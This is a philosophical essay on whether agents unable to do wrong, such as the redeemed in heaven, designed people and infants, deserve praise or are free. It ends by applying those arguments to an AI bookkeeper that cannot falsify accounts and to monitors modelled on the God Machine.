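Diana could have good intentions. Suppose Ernie becomes an engineer and discovers that his company has faked the safety tests on a bridge. If he reports it, he will lose his job. He thinks about his mortgage and about the people who will drive over the bridge, and he reports it. Diana made his zygote thirty years earlier so that he would do this. In another universe, she designs an Ernie who thinks about the same things but keeps quiet because he would rather have his bonus, and the bridge collapses.

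If Mele's first step applies to the Ernie who reports the tests, then that Ernie deserves no praise. This seems harder to accept than the claim that the other Ernie deserves no blame. A driver who had crossed the bridge every morning would want to thank the Ernie who reported the tests, and would probably still want to after hearing about Diana.

Wolf can explain the difference. The Ernie who reported the tests saw what mattered and acted on it, which is all she requires for praise. The other Ernie could not have done better, given how Diana had designed him, so he has an excuse.

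There may be less flattering explanations, however. We are careful about whom we blame because blame can lead to punishment, while undeserved praise does little harm. The driver can also thank Ernie and admire his courage without asking whether he deserves credit. If he does ask, he may hesitate to give Ernie credit, just as he would hesitate to blame the man who kept quiet. So the difference between good and bad design may be smaller for moral credit than for gratitude or admiration.

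Good intentions aren't always enough to earn even gratitude. Suppose that Pereboom's neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason generously, and he gives his savings to White. White would do better to thank the neuroscientists. Ernie, by contrast, has cared about other people all his life and will go on doing so. His concern also responds to what he learns. If the tests had turned out to be genuine, he would have had nothing to report. Plum is generous this time only because someone else pressed a button. Pereboom would say that Plum's reasoning also responds to evidence, and that it fits his character if we suppose he is often generous without the button. In that case we might admire Plum's generosity in general, but it would still be odd to give him much credit for this gift.

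The redeemed would be like Plum if God stepped in whenever one of them was about to choose wrongly, and more like Ernie if God gave them a steady love of what is good.

Pereboom doesn't accept Wolf's asymmetry. In his view, if factors beyond our control determine everything we do, nobody deserves praise or blame in the most basic sense, although we can still admire people and encourage them to do good. He can say that our warmer feelings about the Ernie who reported the tests show only that we like what he did.

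### Whether it matters where virtue comes from

A compatibilist may argue that Ernie differs from ordinary people, for example because he has a designer with plans for him. This is hard to defend, because if lightning had put together the same zygote by chance, Ernie would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision. Other compatibilists accept that Ernie is as responsible as anyone else. Frankfurt's reply to Fischer commits him to this, and so does Edwards's claim, in Part IV of *Freedom of the Will*, that the virtue of a disposition lies in its nature, not its cause.

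He defends the claim with an infinite regress argument in the section *The Essence Of The Virtue and Vice Of Dispositions Of the Heart*. Suppose a man's cruelty is his fault only if it came from an earlier fault of his, and not simply because it is cruelty. Then that earlier fault needs a still earlier one, and we never reach a fault that could make the others blameworthy. Likewise, if a man chose to become virtuous, the choice was good only if he already had some love of virtue when he made it.

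Edwards uses this against a writer who said that "A necessary holiness is no holiness" and that Adam must therefore have chosen to be righteous before he could be righteous. Jonathan Bennett, who modernised the text of Edwards's *Freedom of the Will*, identifies the writer as John Taylor, an English Unitarian. Edwards replies that, if so, Adam's first choice to be righteous could not have been a righteous choice, because no righteousness came before it.

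Edwards admits that it sounds wrong to praise someone for something he did not cause, but he distinguishes two ways of being the author of something. A man is the author of a letter because he chose to write it, but he is the author of his choice only in the sense that he is the one choosing. Nobody can choose to make his first choice, so Edwards thinks that this second kind of authorship must be enough. Ernie has this kind of authorship because he made his decision himself, even though Diana planned it.

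Albert Taylor Bledsoe, an American, criticized Edwards in *A Theodicy* (1854). He agreed that the essence of a virtuous act lies in its nature, but complained that this might only mean that its essence lies in its essence. He held that no one can be virtuous before acting, so God could not have created Adam already virtuous.

Edwards's regress is a good argument against the view that praise depends only on causes, but it doesn't refute the more moderate view that both the nature of a disposition and its origin matter. If two students hand in the same excellent essay, and one of them copied it, the essays are equally good but only one student deserves a good mark. Edwards could answer that the student who copied didn't do the thinking, whereas Ernie did. This seems right, and it is why most of us would give Ernie some credit for his decision. But it doesn't follow that he deserves credit for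 being the sort of man who would make it, and if anyone deserves that credit, Diana does.

### What the compatibilist has to accept

Someone who says that Ernie deserves praise because of his character, wherever it came from, should also say that the Ernie who kept quiet deserves blame. Edwards accepts this. He says that if one person causes another to be wicked, there are two wicked acts, and each person is guilty of his own. So Diana and Ernie would both be to blame for the bridge's collapse.

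The consequence is more troubling if God is the designer. Bledsoe quotes Edwards as saying that God "brought to pass or ordered" what the murderers of Christ did. Edwards thought they were guilty and God was not. Elsewhere in *Freedom of the Will* he compares God to the sun, which gives light by its presence but causes darkness only by going away. The comparison doesn't help much. If I let go of a child because I want her to fall, and I know she will, I can't excuse myself by saying that I only withdrew my hand.

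Wolf's view avoids this consequence because she doesn't blame people whose wrongdoing was determined. But a Christian who adopted it and also believed that God determines everything would have to say that no sinner has ever deserved blame, and would then find it hard to explain why anyone needs forgiveness.

A compatibilist must also give up the usual form of the free will defence, for the reason Pawl and Timpe gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that libertarianism is a minority view among philosophers generally but much more popular among philosophers of religion. The free will defence is probably part of the reason.

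Cowan, a compatibilist, doesn't think much is lost. He imagines sitting on his porch and watching his ten-year-old son pick up a large stone to smash a friend's head. He could stop the boy but lets him kill his friend, and later explains that free will is a great good. Everyone would think this was crazy. Cowan concludes that the value of free will alone could never be God's actual reason for permitting serious evil, whatever free will turns out to be. A compatibilist can still use the free will defence to show that God and evil are logically consistent, since that only requires libertarianism to be possibly true.

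Cowan's example is effective against the claim that freedom is valuable enough to excuse anything. But many believers say that free will makes other goods possible, such as courage or mercy, and Cowan thinks compatibilists can appeal to these goods too. Some such goods seem to depend on evil, because nobody can forgive a friend who has never wronged them. A compatibilist who relies on these goods has to say that they were worth the evil that made them possible, even though God could have filled the world with people like the Ernie who reported the tests.

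## Agents unable to sin from the start, and whether a good maker would create them

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, the Australian philosopher Mackie (1955) argued roughly that a good and omnipotent God would have made a world full of people like that Ernie. He allowed that some suffering might be worth having because of what it makes possible. For example, nobody can sympathise with a friend who is never in pain. But he thought pain also gives people opportunities for cruelty, which a good God would want to get rid of most of all. Believers usually answer that God did not produce the cruelty, because human beings chose it freely. Mackie asked why God could not have made people who always freely choose the good. He reasoned that if a woman can freely tell the truth once without contradiction, she can freely tell it every time.

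People who are able to do wrong but never do would satisfy this request, and so would people who are unable to do wrong. Plantinga's reply deals mainly with the first kind. As *The Problem of Evil and Modern Philosophy I* explains it, he accepts that there are possible worlds in which everyone is free to do wrong and always does right, but he doubts that God could have made one of them actual. God can decide whether to create Anna and where she finds the purse, but if he makes her return it, she doesn't return it freely. Suppose that wherever God puts Anna, she will do at least one wrong thing if he leaves her free. Plantinga calls this "transworld depravity". If every possible person suffers from it, even an omnipotent God cannot create free people who never do wrong.

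Plantinga claims only that this is possible, which would be enough to show that God and evil are logically consistent. Even the possibility is disputed. Daniel Howard-Snyder, quoted in Thai and Pillay's *Can God create humans with free will who never commit evil?* (2020), answers that it is no less reasonable to believe that there must be some possible person who would never go wrong. Mackie later objected that an omnipotent God would not have to accept facts of this kind before he had created anyone.

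In Plantinga's view, people who are unable to do wrong would not be significantly free, so they would lack the moral goodness that makes the risk of evil worth taking. This is harder to accept given that Christians also believe the redeemed in heaven will be unable to do wrong.

### The Heaven Dilemma

Martin (1997), in *Problems with Heaven*, considers two explanations of why God allows evil on earth if he can keep it out of heaven. One is that the redeemed may be physically unable to hurt each other, since a soul without a body can't commit murder. Martin answers that God could then have created people in that harmless form from the start. The other is that people need obstacles to form their characters, but not afterward. Martin replies that diseases, hurricanes and volcanoes would provide enough obstacles without human wickedness.

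A flood can make people brave, as he says, but it also gives them the chance to push someone else out of the last place in the boat. If they are free to do that, human evil is possible again. Natural disasters can therefore replace human evil only if the people who face them are unable to do wrong, and it is disputed whether such people could form characters of their own.

Cushing (2017), in *Evil, Freedom and Heaven*, gives a more formal version of the difficulty, which he calls the Heaven Dilemma. He starts from the beliefs that God is all-powerful, is all-loving and created the universe, and adds six more:

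1. Human beings on earth have free will.
2. God cannot create free beings like us without their doing some evil.
3. Using freedom well is necessary for something so valuable that it can outweigh the evil people do by using freedom badly.
4. Some human beings go to heaven.
5. The redeemed cannot do evil.
6. Heaven is the best possible state for those who live there.

The free will defence requires both that freedom brings evil and that freedom is worth the evil. If free beings inevitably do evil, then the redeemed, who do none, are not free. But if our freedom on earth is so valuable that no state without it could be better, and heaven is better than earth, then the redeemed must be free. The redeemed can't be both free and not free, so at least one of these beliefs is false. Cushing suggests that believers would lose least by giving up the free will defence.

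Both halves of the argument depend on when people need to be able to do evil. The redeemed did plenty of evil on earth, so they fit the claim that free beings do some evil. They are an exception only to the stronger claim that free beings do some evil in every period of their lives. Similarly, the value people gain by using their freedom well might last after they can no longer use it badly. Pawl and Timpe say that the free will defence requires significant freedom for some span of time, not for ever.

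Cushing thinks this kind of answer makes earth look pointless, because anyone's years on earth amount to almost nothing compared with eternity. If God could have had heaven by itself, adding earth would be like building a slightly smaller Taj Mahal with a tin shed on the side.

### The copied world

Pawl and Timpe answer that God could not have had free people in heaven without something like earth. They imagine a copied world that begins at a moment after the Last Judgement. Its people seem to remember the same lives as the redeemed, but nobody in that world lived those lives.

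Sennett's definitions explain why Pawl and Timpe call the redeemed free and their copies unfree. When a redeemed woman refuses to sin, her refusal is remotely undetermined, because at one time on earth nothing yet guaranteed it. But the character God gave her copy has guaranteed the copy's refusal from the first moment. Anselm similarly concluded that his half-made angel was not just, because the angel could only will uprightly.

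Cushing tests this kind of view with two women who arrive in heaven at the same moment. Eartha has lived on earth and formed her character through her own choices. God has only just created Celeste, who by coincidence has exactly the same character and apparent memories. Both women worship God for the same reasons. On Sennett's account, Eartha's worship is freely given love while Celeste is a puppet, even though no examination, down to the last particle, could tell us which woman was which.

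Differences in people's pasts can matter even if nobody can detect them. A woman who falsely remembers pulling a child out of a fire doesn't deserve a medal for it, even if her memory is exactly the same as that of the woman who did it. Celeste therefore deserves no credit for the struggles that she thinks made her good. But she is really worshipping God now, and it is much less obvious why her past should make her worship unfree.

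In Cushing's next example, a machine malfunctions and makes an exact duplicate of his sister. In one possible world only his sister survives, in another only the duplicate does, and each goes on to live the same life. He thinks the duplicate would act as freely as his sister, although the duplicate did not form her own character. Most people would probably agree. However, the duplicate differs from Celeste because the sister's free choices formed the duplicate's character. A defender of the history requirement can say that Celeste is more like Ernie, whose character a designer chose.

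The requirement also seems to treat people unequally. Cushing imagines Clay, whose character is easy to change, and Rock, whose character is extremely rigid. Each does the same good deed by an undetermined choice. The deed starts Clay on the way to becoming a better man, while Rock is as bad as ever the next day. If Clay alone is on his way to being free in heaven, he owes this partly to a flexibility he did nothing to acquire. Purgatory might give Rock more time to change, but that won't help if he is rigid enough.

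It is also unclear why people need *wrong* options to form their characters. On Robert Kane's account, people form their characters by choosing when they are torn between two things they want. Cushing points out that they must already have both desires. If a businesswoman on her way to a meeting is tempted to ignore someone who needs help, her selfishness was part of her before she chose. God could have given her only good desires, which might still conflict. She might then have been torn between teaching and medicine, and her undetermined choices would have shaped her character without hurting anyone.

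Pawl and Timpe already accept that people can make undetermined choices among good things. They would have to say that such choices can determine whether a woman becomes a teacher or a doctor but don't make her good, since she would have been good either way. This answer is reasonable, but it means that helping to make oneself good must be valuable enough to justify all the harm people have done while able to do wrong.

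Cowan doubts that creatures need such a period. He imagines God creating Adam and Eve with perfectly holy characters, able to choose among good things but unable to sin. He finds it "completely mystifying" that anyone would deny they were responsible for their choices. After all, God never had a period in which he could have sinned. Pawl and Timpe reply that God has his character essentially, cannot change, exists outside time and may be identical with his own goodness, whereas creatures differ in all these ways.

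These are good reasons to think God could not have had such a period, but they don't show that a creature needs one. A better argument is that nobody else made God good. Cowan replies that God did not choose his character either.

### Strong and weak free will defences

Cowan distinguishes two versions of the free will defence:

- According to the *strong* version, free will is good enough in itself to justify the moral evil that will occur if it exists. God wants a world that contains this good and cannot have it without evil.
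- According to the *weak* version, free will is necessary for certain other moral goods, such as some of the virtues, and these goods justify the evil. God wants a world that contains them and cannot have them without creatures who have free will and will do evil.

A defender of the strong version has trouble explaining heaven. If the free will that justifies evil includes the ability to do wrong, it is odd that the redeemed are better off without that ability. If it doesn't, God could have given everyone free will without any evil.

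The weak version avoids this problem, because people can give up a means once it has served its purpose. But its defenders have to name a good that people could have only if they were at some time able to do wrong. Courage is a doubtful candidate, since a woman who could never abandon a child might still be frightened when she goes into a burning house to save one. Forgiveness requires that someone has done wrong, but not that the person who forgives could have. Better candidates are a character that someone has helped to form in herself and a love that she could have refused.

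Cowan's story of the boy who kills his friend with a stone is an objection to the strong version. A referee complained that he should have weighed all the evil in the world against the value of everyone's freedom, including the great goods people have freely brought about. Cowan answered that anyone who counts those further goods is now defending the weak version. He added that if freedom by itself can't justify one serious evil, it can't justify millions.

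Pawl and Timpe concede that the strong version is false and deny ever holding it. They complain that Cowan shortened one of their sentences, omitting that free will only *possibly* justifies evil, and only together with other goods that depend on it. So both sides agree that free will alone is not valuable enough to justify the evil people do with it.

### Those who die in infancy

If the good that justifies evil is a character one has helped to form, people who die in infancy seem to miss it. Cushing describes Sanne, a Dutch baby with a genetic condition that made her skin come off when anyone touched her. She died of pneumonia about six months after the hospital sent her home, far too young to have made a choice that formed her character. If she is now in heaven and unable to sin, her good character comes entirely from God, as Celeste's does.

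Cushing calls such people "Little Angel Automatons". Sennett's view implies that millions of the redeemed will never have the freedom that was supposed to justify all the misery on earth. If so, heaven would already contain many people like those in the copied world, and that world would be less fanciful than it sounds.

Cushing considers several replies. One is that every embryo makes a character-forming choice before it dies, which is not believable. Another is that nobody is a person until she has made such a choice, but then infants would have no life after death. A third is that infants might grow up in purgatory and make their choices there. Cushing objects that if they can do this, nobody needs earth. That is a good objection to the claim that people can form their characters only on earth. It does not refute the claim that people need some period in which they can do wrong, since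 the infants would have that period in purgatory.

Finally, one might say that the infants are not free but are just as happy as everyone else. Cushing answers that freedom would then not benefit those who have it, and God would be making people suffer for something none of them could experience. This assumes that nothing can benefit people unless they can feel the difference. Many of us would disagree, since we would rather have a faithful husband than one who deceives us so well that we never find out.

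Pruss (2026) suggests a way to say that the infants are free after all. In *A nuanced compatibilism and the problem of heavenly freedom*, a blog post dated 22 April 2026, he proposes that people can be free without being able to do otherwise, but that it is better to be free and able to do otherwise. To explain why the redeemed don't have this better kind of freedom, Pruss argues that some things are well worth doing once but much less worth repeating. Reading *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, Agatha Christie's detective novel, has some value, but rereading it doesn't have much. Choosing God while able to refuse him may be similar. People who have done it on earth would gain little by doing it again, and being certain of choosing rightly would be more valuable for them.

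On this proposal, Sanne is free in heaven even though she made no earlier choices from which her freedom could derive. She has still lost something by dying early, because she never chose God when she could have refused him, and Pruss finds this intuitive. God could give her that opportunity after death, but then she might refuse. Pruss thinks that the value of the opportunity and the risk of refusal are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. God can therefore reasonably act on either, as he did when he took the risk with us but guaranteed that some infants would never refuse him.

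The novel is an imperfect comparison, since a first reading is special mainly because the reader doesn't yet know who committed the murder. Marriage seems closer, and repetition matters more in a marriage. A husband who could have left at any time and stayed for forty years seems to have given his wife something he could not give her on their wedding day. Pruss could reply that she values his love and would happily do without the possibility of his leaving. But then it is less clear why she should have wanted him to be able to refuse her in the first place.

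Pruss admits that his proposal weakens the free will defence. Believers could then say only that it was reasonable for God to let people reject him, not that it was better overall. Pruss mentions the risk that people might reject God, but they may also hurt each other. A rock climber may reasonably risk his own life, but not the lives of people walking below. The proposal therefore needs a further argument to justify the risk to victims. Pruss doesn't endorse the proposal and says only that he thinks it is possible.

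### Whether a creature unable to sin would have to be divine

God could avoid these problems by making creatures unable to sin from their first moment, if that is possible. Thai and Pillay argue that it isn't, because such creatures would have to be God. They say that if God is identical with each of his attributes, as the doctrine of divine simplicity implies, he can't pass on one without the others, just as nobody can give a diamond's clarity to a piece of iron. On their view, if Adam had been unable to sin, he would also have been omnipotent, and so would have been God. But God is uncreated, so God could not have created an Adam who was unable to sin.

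This argument would exclude too much. God's knowledge is also one of his attributes, so by the same reasoning no creature could know anything without being omnipotent. Thai and Pillay say that Adam had *some* free will, as God does. They might reply that free will comes in degrees and inability to sin does not. But they also believe that the redeemed will be unable to sin, and few Christians expect the redeemed to be omnipotent.

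Thai and Pillay argue that the redeemed cannot sin because a spiritual marriage between Christ and the Church lets believers share in the divine nature. If they are right, a creature can be unable to sin, since the redeemed are still creatures. Thai and Pillay would need another argument to show that God could not unite people with himself in this way as soon as he created them. They also quote a remark by William Lane Craig that raises a similar difficulty for the claim that creatures are corruptible by their very nature. That claim can't be right if the redeemed will be unable to sin.

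They also report Evan Fales's suggestion that God could make a perfect creature, exactly like himself except that it would not exist independently of everything else. But God would not have to make a creature that perfect for it to be unable to sin. Aquinas held that no creature is unable to sin by nature but that God can make one unable to sin by grace. Most theologians believe that God has done something like this for a human soul, because they think Christ was unable to sin even as a man. Thai and Pillay could say that Christ is an exception because he is a divine person, but his human soul is still created.

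### What a maker has reason to do

Whether God should have made people unable to sin is a different question from whether such people would deserve praise. Parents who could safely ensure that their daughter never became an alcoholic would probably do it, even though she would then earn no credit for staying sober. Conversely, a compatibilist could give Celeste full credit for loving God and still understand why God might want love from some people who could have refused it.

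The best reason for making people unable to do wrong is that nobody would murder, betray or torture anyone. These people could still love each other and choose what work to do. Their maker would also have no crimes of theirs to answer for. Cowan sees no important moral difference between God causing a crime for the sake of a greater good and knowingly permitting it for the same reason. He cites Paul Helm's observation that even if people have libertarian freedom, God created Hitler and kept him alive while knowing what he would do. Even if causing a crime is worse than permitting it, a maker with this knowledge could still bear some responsibility.

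The main reason not to make such people is that they would have played no part in becoming good and could never have withheld their love. If friendship requires that a person could have refused it, as Brown believes, their maker could not be friends with them in the fullest sense. These people would also have nothing to forgive.

How much these reasons count depends partly on who benefits. If a woman is better off for having made herself honest, that is a reason to let her do it. But if the only benefit is that a certain kind of love exists, and nobody is better off for it, it is easy to sympathise with Cushing's complaint that God would be using people as pawns.

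Even when someone does benefit, it may not be the person who was harmed. Cowan's son may grow up, repent and become a better man through his own choices, but his dead friend will never have that opportunity on earth. God could compensate the friend with eternal happiness in heaven, but that would not explain why God let the killing happen. Someone who says God was right to make people able to do wrong, because it lets them form their own characters, still has to justify this to those who died before they could do so.

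## What the theological cases imply for AI designed never to do wrong

Some philosophers favour moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives or conduct, if necessary with drugs or genetic changes. The bioethicist John Harris fears that this would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Anyone who wanted to design an AI never to do wrong would have to answer the same objection.

### The freedom to fall

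In *Paradise Lost*, Milton has God say that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, takes this to mean that even God could not have made us unable to fall and still left us free. People who know what is good still have to choose it, and Harris thinks they have no choice to make without the freedom to fall: "There is no virtue in doing what you must". He doesn't object to teaching children right from wrong or to passing laws against racism, because these give people reasons to behave well without making it impossible to behave badly.

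*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, points out that Milton's line can mean two things. If it means that people are already good enough, it is false, and Harris himself admits how often they give in to temptation. If it means only that they have the capacity to be good, helping them use it seems fine. Someone who can keep his temper might still welcome a pill that made it easier. This is a good defence of help, but it doesn't cover an intervention that makes wrongdoing impossible.

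A Christian can reply here that God and the redeemed cannot fall either, and that Christians have traditionally called them free. If there is no virtue in doing what you must, the God who speaks Milton's line has no virtue himself. This wouldn't trouble Harris, who says in *Moral Blindness* that the familiar gods are fictional or mythical, or else that their differences cancel out. Believers cannot accept his principle without an exception for heaven, but other people need a different reason to doubt it.

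Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, quote Harris as saying that some version of compatibilism is probably right. They suggest that he should then take "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had decided to. On this reading, a cashier who finds stealing unthinkable could still have stolen, because nothing would have stopped her if she had decided to, whereas a cashier whose hand would have frozen over the till could not. If Harris adopted this reading, he could object to the frozen hand but not to the honest character, and he would have to say that the honest cashier is not strictly unable to steal. Classical compatibilists have similar trouble saying that the redeemed are unable to sin.

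Another reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, offers Harris a choice between two views of freedom. If freedom is compatible with determinism, a well-chosen treatment would only make people act as a morally perfect person acts now. If freedom requires that nothing determines whether we do what we think is good, our freedom would keep any treatment from being fully effective. However, this second view implies that a maker who wants to guarantee good conduct has to remove freedom, and a libertarian about free will would say the same about an AI.

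### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, or has just decided to, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea. It works within nanoseconds, and nobody notices. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

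Persson and Savulescu adapted an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In their version, you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, your brain contains a mechanism that would have made you decide this if you had been about to decide anything else. You could not have decided wrongly. But the mechanism did nothing, and you decided for the same reasons as someone without it, so they think you deserve just as much praise.

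Harris compares this to being in a room you don't know is locked, and says you would not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that you could still stay freely. They imagine that you could get up and try the door but don't bother because you want to stay. It would be peculiar if a lock you freely chose not to test made your staying unfree.

This seems right about a mechanism that never operates. But when the God Machine does change a man's mind, he refrains from murder because of the machine, and praising him would be a mistake. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people under the machine seem unable to give anyone, including themselves, warranted praise for not committing terrible crimes. A man whose rage passes cannot tell whether the machine calmed him. This shows that nobody would know who deserved praise, but some people could still deserve it.

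*Better living through chemistry* argues that the God Machine could make people unfree even if it would intervene only when they chose to act immorally. The argument relies on Philip Pettit's view that freedom means not being under someone else's power, so a slave whose master never gives orders is still unfree. This is a serious objection to letting anyone build the machine, but freedom in Pettit's sense is different from the control that responsibility requires, since the same slave can deserve a great deal of praise for her honesty.

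Persson and Savulescu also compare their machine with the Christian God. They argue that the many people who are comfortable with a God who knows all their thoughts can hardly complain that the machine would invade their privacy. God could also prevent every atrocity, but he doesn't. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who asks why God lets a couple abuse their little daughter so that human beings can know good and evil. They think the machine is better in this respect because it would stop the parents. But Harris calls the machine "a million times worse than Milton's God".

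Both sides compare the machine with what God does on earth. In heaven, as Scotus describes it, God acts much more like the machine, except that he prevents every sin and the redeemed already love him.

### What an AI would have to be like

These arguments apply to an AI only if it is a moral agent, meaning that it understands reasons and acts on them, and if it cannot do wrong, rather than being very unlikely to. As of October 2026, no AI system is known to meet the second condition. Philosophers and theologians disagree about whether one could meet the first. *Machine Ethics* argues that a machine could not act ethically simply by imitating how others behave. Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, says that AI algorithms do not yet have volition, understanding or purposes in the way human beings do. If a system isn't an agent, its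 inability to do wrong raises no question about freedom. We don't praise a pocket calculator for being unable to be dishonest, just as Anselm didn't praise the falling stone.

Nobody seems to have published an application of the problem of heavenly freedom to AI. The nearest works ask other questions:

- Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, discusses how debates about God's role as creator would change if human beings created a technological singularity.
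- Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether a friendly superintelligent AI would make human beings less free.
- Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, compares God's traditional attributes with those of a superintelligence.

Dorobantu comes closest to discussing what these cases imply for AI when he asks how a maker can create something free while being responsible for every ingredient and instruction in it. He suggests that God faced this dilemma in creating us, but he doesn't discuss the redeemed. The application below is therefore new reasoning, not a summary of an existing debate.

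### A bookkeeper that cannot falsify accounts

Marta owns a furniture company and uses an AI system to keep its accounts. The bank will renew her loan only if the company made a profit last year, but it made a small loss. She asks the AI to record a large January sale in December. The AI cannot falsify accounts, and it refuses. To make it more like the redeemed, suppose it can't do wrong in any other way either, such as by humiliating her for asking.

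The AI bookkeeper could not be honest in quite the way God is good. Aquinas says God's will is its own standard, but the bookkeeper's entries have to match sales that happened regardless of what it writes. Still, perhaps honesty could be essential to it. Guleserian, in *Divine Freedom and the Problem of Evil*, argues that an omnipotent God could create beings whose wills are essentially perfect. Even if engineers could do this too, the bookkeeper would still have makers, and *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense* argues that no creature could be logically determined to lead a wholly good life and also be externally free in leading it. This is plausible, because whoever knowingly creates a being that can only be good has settled that it will be good. So a libertarian who calls God free because nothing else made him good has to call the bookkeeper's refusal to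 make a false entry unfree. Talbott could still call it free, as he was inclined to call Suzie Determined free, as long as the bookkeeper's own reasoning controls what it does.

The bookkeeper may instead refuse because it understands what fraud does to people. The bank would lend money it might never get back, and suppliers who trusted the accounts could lose theirs. Aquinas would doubt that this understanding is enough to make a false entry impossible, since the bookkeeper doesn't see God and the false entry might do some good by saving the jobs of Marta's eleven employees. Understanding the harm could make the bookkeeper very reliable, but an inability of Aquinas's kind would require an understanding that people don't have in this life and don't know how to build. If the bookkeeper somehow had that understanding, Wolf would have every reason to call its refusal free and praiseworthy. A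 libertarian who thinks people must help to form their own characters would admire the refusal without giving the bookkeeper credit for it.

Marta's software might also reject any entry that doesn't match an invoice. The bookkeeper could still be eager to please her and try to enter the false sale, but this filter would block it. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the same point about people, who might lose the freedom to act on their immoral motives but still have the motives. If deciding to steal is already a sin, then deciding to deceive the bank is already wrong, so the bookkeeper can still do wrong. The filter only keeps false sales out of the accounts, and the bookkeeper deserves no praise for that.

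A monitor modelled on the God Machine would change the decision itself. If the bookkeeper refuses for its own reasons and the monitor does nothing, the monitor doesn't reduce the bookkeeper's freedom to refuse or the praise it deserves. If the monitor has to intervene, any praise should go to the people who installed it. If the monitor kept a record, Marta could find out which had happened, so she would be better placed than people living under the God Machine.

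Careful makers would probably want a system that cares about honest accounts, and a filter in case it doesn't. We could still praise the bookkeeper under such a strict limit, provided the limit isn't why it behaves well. Its makers could also keep it away from temptation by letting it work only for owners who never ask for false entries. But then its record would reflect its circumstances more than its character, as with Smith, whose wife keeps him out of temptation.

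A bookkeeper that had formed its own character would have a better claim to credit. Suppose that in its first year it noticed that it had made a mistake nobody else would have found, considered hiding it, and told Marta. After many decisions like this one, it could no longer bring itself to make a false entry. If nothing determined those decisions, and it could see roughly what they were turning it into, a libertarian can hold it responsible for refusing now, as she would Teresa. But if Kittle is right about derivative freedom, she shouldn't also say that it refuses freely.

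The makers would more likely try to give the bookkeeper a good character themselves. It would then be like Ernie, whose zygote Diana put together so that he would do what she had planned. The bookkeeper thinks about the loan, the eleven jobs and the bank, judges that it must not deceive the bank, and refuses. Wolf would call this refusal free and praise it, and a libertarian would call it unfree. I think the bookkeeper, like Ernie, deserves some credit for its decision, while its makers, like Diana, deserve the credit for its character. The bank can thank the bookkeeper, since it meant to protect the bank.

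After refusing, the AI may still have several good options. It could help Marta write an honest plan for the bank, or look for a lender that accepts companies with small losses. If it could have done less, it earns further credit for this help, no matter who made it honest, just as Ruth, the honest doctor, earned further credit for staying an extra hour with her patient.

The table compares the bookkeeper with the theological cases. The angel is the half-made one from Anselm's *On the Fall of the Devil*, who has only the will for uprightness.

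| Agent | Inability in the will or outside it | Understanding of why the act is wrong | Part in forming the character | Other maker | Good options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | In the will | Complete | None, but nothing else formed it | None | Yes, such as whether to create a world |
| The redeemed, unable to sin because they see God | In the will | Yes | Depends on how they came to have a right will | God | Yes |
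| The redeemed, kept by God from using their power to sin | Outside it | Yes | Depends on how they came to love God | God | Yes |
| The redeemed, placed only in sin-free circumstances | Outside it | Yes | Possibly a large part | God | Yes |
| The redeemed, with characters they helped to form | In the will | Yes | A real part, though God may finish the work | God | Yes, except in Sennett's version |
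| The redeemed, with characters that come entirely from God | In the will | Yes | None | God | Yes, at least among equally good ones |
| The infant who dies and enters heaven | In the will | Yes, once in heaven | None, unless it makes choices after death | God | Yes |
| Anselm's angel | In the will | Yes, but it has no other desire to restrain | None | God | None that Anselm describes |
| The AI bookkeeper | In the will if it cares about honest accounts; outside it if only a filter stops it | Yes, by assumption | None, unless training counts | Fallible human beings | Yes |

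The bookkeeper is most like the infant, whose good character also came from someone else rather than from its own choices. A Christian who believes that such infants are free and good in heaven cannot deny that the bookkeeper is free and good merely because it never had a chance to do wrong. If she thinks infants need a period of choice after death, she should think the bookkeeper needs one too.

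The bookkeeper is less like Anselm's angel, because it can also care about Marta's employees and see why she asked. But it can't act on that concern when doing so would be dishonest, so it still falls short of what Anselm required of a just angel.

### Makers who can be wrong

The infant's character comes from God, who cannot be mistaken about what is good, whereas the bookkeeper's makers can be mistaken. If their design succeeds completely, the bookkeeper will be unable to depart from their standard, but it will be unable to do wrong only if that standard is right.

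Suppose the accounts belong to a hospital in an occupied town, and soldiers are searching them for payments made on behalf of a family in hiding. A human bookkeeper might disguise the payments, and most of us would admire her for it. The AI could refuse to hand over the accounts, but if a refusal would give the family away, its inability to falsify them would help the soldiers. Augustine and Kant held that lying is wrong even to save a life. If they are right, the makers chose a good standard. But the makers would need to know this before building a bookkeeper that can't depart from that standard, and philosophers still disagree about whether such a lie is wrong.

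Dorobantu describes a more ambitious project suggested in 1986 by the computer scientist Edmund Furse, who thought people might one day build a computational model of a saint and observe how it behaved in different situations. Dorobantu replies that the builders would need either a complete theory of holiness or millions of examples of holy behaviour for the machine to generalise from. People would have to label the examples, and he asks who would be qualified to do it. He also discusses a theological worry that if sin affects everything in creation, a machine will reflect its makers' moral failings, much as current algorithms reflect the biases of their programmers and data.

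This doesn't show that the project is hopeless, since imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are. A son may notice that his parents are unfair to their neighbours and decide to be fair himself. But he can improve on his parents only if his upbringing has left him able to depart from their standard.

Letting a machine revise its standard is dangerous too. Harris argues in *Moral Blindness* that any machine worthy of the name God Machine would have to think for itself, and could reason its way to a terrible conclusion. In his example, the machine decides that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, so it engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Persson and Savulescu prefer some fixed limits. They would let an elected assembly review which borderline acts the machine prevents, but have the machine stop the assembly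 from ever permitting the torture of innocent people. It is easier to agree on a limit like that than on a rule for keeping accounts, whose writers might have forgotten about occupied towns.

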